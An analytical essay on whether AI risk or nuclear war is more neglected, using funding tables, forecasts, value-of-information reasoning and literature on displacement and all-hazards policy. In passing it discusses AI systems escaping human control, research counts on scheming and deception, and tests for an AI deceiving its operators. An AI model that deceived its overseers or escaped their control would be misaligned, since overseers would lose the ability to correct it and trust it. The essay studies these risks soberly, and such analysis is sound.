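People who agree that effort should go where it reduces risk the most can still prioritise different hazards. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* proposes that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It conservatively estimates that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Anyone who accepts this will compare AI with nuclear war mainly by the chance that each ends humanity, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters ranked AI highest on that measure. Anyone who mainly wants to protect people alive today will also care a great deal about a nuclear war that leaves survivors.

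Research usually reduces a risk by helping people choose what to do, rather than directly. Barrett (2017) therefore values research by the expected value of perfect information, using asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war as examples. This is how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by learning the truth before choosing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting an arsenal is equally likely to lower the risk of nuclear war by one percentage point or to raise it by one. A government that decides now can expect no gain from cutting. If a study could reveal the true effect, the government would cut only if cutting helped, for an expected gain of half a percentage point. But if no finding would change the government's decision, the study is worth nothing by this measure, even if nobody has ever published a study on the question.

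The preference for small fields depends on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, so the thousandth researcher adds less than the tenth. In a simple model, every doubling of effort removes the same fraction of the risk, and then:

risk removed by one more dollar is proportional to probability × tractability ÷ dollars already spent

Tractability here means the fraction of a risk that doubling its funding would remove. For example, two risks might each have a 4% probability, with one receiving $10 million and the other $100 million. If doubling the funding removes a tenth of either risk, it cuts each by 0.4 percentage points but costs ten times as much for the better-funded one. If doubling removes only a hundredth of the poorly funded risk but still a tenth of the other, each added dollar reduces both risks by the same amount, and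 lower funding is no longer a reason to favor the smaller field.

Some fields are small because there is little to do in them. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that flood basalt eruptions, vast lava flows that probably contributed to three mass extinctions, might conceivably threaten humanity. Nobody has a way to stop one. In other small fields, each new team can add more than the last, at least at first. One team of nuclear winter modellers can produce a forecast, but it takes several independent teams to check it, so the third team may add more than the second.

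It is uncertain whether cutting nuclear arsenals would reduce the overall risk from nuclear war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that smaller arsenals would make the worst war less deadly but might make war more likely. More attention to a risk can also do harm. Bostrom feared that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression or restrict civil liberties, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a similar warning by Cremer and Kemp about pre-emptive military action and authoritarian rule.

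Research also needs people who will use it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, describes a gap between risk analysis and policy and wants researchers to bring their findings into debates that policymakers are already having. The US Department of Defense does not consider nuclear winter in its policy or planning, according to Scouras, and more papers on the subject might not change that.

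### What the counts and probabilities leave out

Counts of effort miss secret, unpublished and differently labelled work, but they can also include much work done for another purpose. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and spent billions of dollars studying the effects of the explosions. Scouras explains that most of this research served Cold War targeting, so it concentrated on blast, craters and ground shock. Researchers paid less attention to fire, and they never adequately studied the social, political and economic effects. Much of what would make nuclear war a global catastrophe remains uncertain, so total spending would overstate how well scientists understand it.

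80,000 Hours' view of nuclear security shows that whether a problem counts as neglected depends heavily on whose effort is included. A donor can reasonably ignore government spending when considering a project that governments would never fund. The donor can then conclude that philanthropists neglect nuclear war, but not that the world as a whole does.

Probabilities are an even less reliable measure of risk. In the 2005 survey of proliferation and security specialists, the median answer was 20%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Only 18 of the 79 respondents chose the most common range, 1% to 9%. President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, who helped him manage the crisis, later put it at no more than 1 in 100.

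Even a single estimate can change when others cite it. Scouras reports Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to nuclear use as 1 to 2 in 1,000. Futter, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear war, public health, the COVID-19 epidemic*, cite Hellman's work for a nuclear risk of 2% a year. They may be citing a different quantity, but a reader who divided attention by "Hellman's estimate" could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

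Comparing attention with estimated risk may also be circular. People tend to study the risks they already think likely, so a panel of specialists may begin with high estimates. As a field grows, its researchers describe more ways for things to go wrong and publish more estimates, which later forecasters read. If attention raises estimates in this way, dividing attention by estimated probability hides part of any imbalance. The excess attention to a popular hazard looks smaller than it is, because the hazard's estimated probability has risen along with its budget, and the neglect of an obscure hazard looks smaller too.

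The evidence for this is mixed. Many of the 2022 tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, but its nuclear specialists gave nuclear catastrophe no higher a probability than experts on other subjects did. Concern about AI also extends well beyond the people who study its dangers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 37.8% and 51.4% of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

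### Dividing money by probability

These weaknesses matter more because reasonable choices of figures give different answers. The table divides a year's spending by the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, so "per point" means for each percentage point of probability. The narrow measure of spending counts only private donations. The wider one adds the cost of AI safety staff in governments and companies to the AI figure, and the US nonproliferation budget to the nuclear figure. The probabilities come from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. AI experts gave 12% for AI, and nuclear experts gave 8% for nuclear weapons.

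| Spending | Forecasters | AI, per point | Nuclear war, per point | Gets less for its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private donations, 2025 | Superforecasters | $266 million | $7.5 million | Nuclear war |
| Private donations, 2025 | Experts | $47 million | $3.8 million | Nuclear war |
| Wider total, 2025 | Superforecasters | $381 million | $607 million | AI |
| Wider total, 2025 | Experts | $68 million | $303 million | AI |
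| Wider total, 2026 | Superforecasters | $984 million | $607 million | Nuclear war |
| Wider total, 2026 | Experts | $175 million | $303 million | AI |

The 2026 rows use the donations that Manifund expects for AI and leave everything else at its 2025 level.

In 2025, whether AI got less money for its risk than nuclear war did depends entirely on whose money is counted, because both groups' forecasts give the same answer. AI gets less for its risk when the ratio of AI to nuclear spending is lower than the ratio of their probabilities, which is about 0.5 for the superforecasters and 1.5 for the experts. In the wider total, the spending ratio was about 0.3 in 2025, so AI got less for its risk on either group's forecasts. The ratio may reach almost 0.9 in 2026, in which case AI would get less for its risk on the experts' forecasts but more on the superforecasters'.

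Either of two other changes would again make AI the more neglected hazard on the wider measure. The first is to raise the superforecasters' figure for AI to 9%, a rough adjustment for its unexpectedly fast progress since 2022, which would give AI $233 million per percentage point in 2026. The second is to use the probability of extinction instead of catastrophe. Neither change reverses the result for private donations alone.

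Differences in tractability could overturn any of these results. On the superforecasters' figures, private donors give AI 35 times as much per point as nuclear war, so under the simple model of diminishing returns they would have to think AI is 35 times as tractable to prefer giving to it. In the two 2026 rows the gap is less than twofold, so a modest difference in tractability would outweigh it.

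### Is AI catastrophe still under-studied?

Much of the growth in AI safety research has been in subjects only loosely connected with catastrophe. Over eight years, the main machine learning conferences accepted just 101 papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biorisk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an AI Index figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI funding in 2023. All private donations to AI safety in 2025 totalled about 2% of that. If powerful AI arrives sooner than people expected, researchers will also have less time to make it safe.

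In 2013, Bostrom gave a reason to expect such a shortage when he warned that new money could go to minor risks, which established disciplines could study with familiar methods. The subjects he thought far more important were superintelligence, advanced molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism, future synthetic biology and risks related to the idea that we live in a simulation. He called this a danger and did not say how likely it was, though people often treat the passage as a prediction.

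The warning did not come true for AI's share of the money. In 2025, the largest funder of AI safety gave more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. AI also has the most papers of any hazard in the labelled literature. Of Bostrom's other subjects, synthetic biology has its own cluster in that literature, but nanotechnology, totalitarianism and the simulation idea do not.

The warning applies better within AI safety. A machine learning researcher can study adversarial robustness with familiar tools, and the conferences accepted 298 papers on it, compared with 34 on scheming and deception. But interpretability, the largest subfield, also uses familiar tools and could help people detect a dangerous system, so the problems that are convenient to study are not always minor.

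Governments have come closer to doing what Bostrom feared. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on familiar local natural hazards and leaving out global catastrophes. They want it to include nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics, so their criticism is evidence of a bias towards familiar dangers but not of a particular neglect of AI.

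Bostrom also worried that research would drift towards catastrophes that pose little or no existential risk. Work on feeding survivors of a nuclear war might be an example by his standard, but anyone who wants to prevent billions of deaths, whether or not humanity would recover, will consider it progress.

Opponents of more AI safety funding can reply that comparing it with all AI investment proves little, since nobody knows what ratio would be enough. There may also be too few researchers for the money available. AI safety donors expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while technical staff were growing by about a fifth a year at the last headcount. Even if that figure is an underestimate, donors may soon be competing for the same people, and an extra dollar would then buy less than it did in 2022.

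### The case for more work on nuclear war

Scouras makes a strong case that researchers know too little about nuclear war as a global catastrophe, despite the size of the nuclear literature. He calls existing knowledge "woefully inadequate" for fully assessing the consequences. He thinks the topics most in need of research are nuclear winter and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. A large pulse surprised American scientists during a high-altitude test in 1962. A treaty banned such tests the following year, so later researchers had to rely on models. They still cannot say whether an attack would cause minor disturbances or bring down the whole electricity grid.

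Futter and colleagues say public concern about nuclear war has almost disappeared since the 1980s, although the danger has not. They suggest this is because people overlook the scale of an unlikely event, worry more about things they have experienced, and feel powerless to prevent nuclear war. Another reason they give is that the public and journalists can attend to only a few issues at a time.

Futter and colleagues' estimate of expected deaths shows why scale matters. For the next 50 years, they use a median probability of 10% for a nuclear conflict and a median death toll of one million, which multiply to 100,000 deaths. But both quantities have a small chance of being far higher, and when they combined the full distributions, they got an average of 29 million deaths. Dividing attention by probability alone would miss nearly all of this difference.

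They also conclude that there is little reason to think climate change is the greater hazard, citing an estimate of 241,000 extra deaths a year, or about 2.5 million over ten years. But their nuclear figure covers 50 years. At the same yearly rate, climate change would kill about 12 million people in that time, so the nuclear figure is two to three times as high, rather than twelve times.

People who care most about extinction make the main objection to giving nuclear war priority, and Scouras partly supports them. He thinks there is "simply no credible scenario" in which nobody survives a nuclear war to repopulate the earth. He also thinks analysts often cannot tell whether a proposed policy would make the world safer. This uncertainty lowers the policy's expected benefit but raises the value of research that could settle the question. By Barrett's reasoning, such uncertainty is a good reason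 to fund studies before campaigns.

The evidence on public concern also needs updating, because Futter and colleagues wrote in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Large-scale war has since risen to fourth in the UN's ranking of global risks, and both the UN and the US Congress have ordered new studies of the effects of nuclear war. Concern has recovered faster than private funding, which in 2025 was still far below its earlier level.

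### Does AI take effort from other problems?

Some critics think AI catastrophe gets too much attention because the case for it is weak. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument with two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

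Müller and Cannon find no single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises of the argument for AI catastrophe true. The first premise is that an AI system could become intelligent enough to escape human control. That would take general intelligence, including the ability to step back from a task and ask what else matters, as a chess player can when something more important comes up. But a system with that ability could also question its goals. The second premise, that intelligence is compatible with any goal, holds only if intelligence means skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. A program with only that skill, such as one that plays superb Go, has no obvious way to start thinking about the world beyond the board.

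A defender can reply that a system might understand the moral case against its goal and still not care. Müller and Cannon answer that this reply needs a further assumption about motivation, which someone would have to defend. Their argument does not apply to misuse, where a person supplies the bad goal. They also do not claim that work on AI takes effort away from other risks. They accept that badly designed or badly used AI might cause a catastrophe without superintelligence, and because they could be wrong, they call existential risk from AI "worth investigating".

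*Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article in which critics complain that people worried about AI obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others. More often, critics contrast a future AI catastrophe with harm that AI does now, such as bias and misinformation, as a 2023 editorial in *Nature* did.

The best experimental test of this more common complaint is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

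This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a ministry or a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make already documented harms less visible.

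Swoboda and colleagues looked in politics and business for signs that concern about AI catastrophe had displaced attention to AI's present harms, and found few. The governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that donors had continued to fund organisations working on it. They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, but allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

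The researchers selected their examples, and one researcher works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The evidence also predates the rapid growth in AI safety grants in 2025 and 2026, when displacement would be easier to see. Steady funding for AI ethics does not rule out displacement either, since that funding might have grown faster if existential risk had received less attention.

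Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on whether reading about AI makes people less worried about nuclear war or pandemics, but grant records offer some clues. The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave nuclear work before the boom in AI grants, and the reason it gave was unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown alongside its AI grants. The most likely case of AI displacing another risk is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which seems to have moved away from nuclear work as it gave more to AI.

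Jehn and colleagues suspect that many researchers moved from one hazard to another during COVID-19, but AI has not caused a comparable fall in papers on other hazards. AI may still attract young researchers who would otherwise have studied nuclear weapons or disease, but that shift would take years to appear in paper counts.

### When hazards share causes

All these comparisons treat the hazards as separate, but Sepasspour (2023) argues in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* that they share drivers, such as rivalry between powerful states, economic growth and new technology. Easing tension between the United States and China could reduce both the risk of nuclear war and the pressure to release AI systems before they are safe. Anyone counting the effort spent on each hazard would struggle to decide which one to count that work under.

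One catastrophe can also make another worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to organise a mission to divert an asteroid. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI need not be superintelligent to contribute to an existential catastrophe, because the social and political harms of present systems could magnify other dangers. Some work on misinformation or surveillance might therefore reduce existential risk without mentioning it.

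GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, also by Sepasspour, recommends that governments prepare for several catastrophes together, as they already do for ordinary disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear winter, a huge volcanic eruption and a long failure of the electricity grid each have a 2% chance of happening, and that a food programme would prevent a tenth of the deaths from any of them. An analyst who looks only at nuclear war would count this as equivalent to cutting risk by 0.2 percentage points, but across all three hazards the same spending is worth 0.6 points. Specialists who each rank programmes for a single hazard could therefore all reject one that is worth funding.

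Governments still have to divide a budget, and many measures work against only one hazard, such as crisis hotlines between nuclear powers, vaccine factories, and tests for whether an AI system is deceiving its operators. Preparations that serve several hazards, such as stored food and spare power supplies, help only if there are survivors. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to leave no survivors, so these preparations are a poorer substitute for prevention when the hazard is AI.
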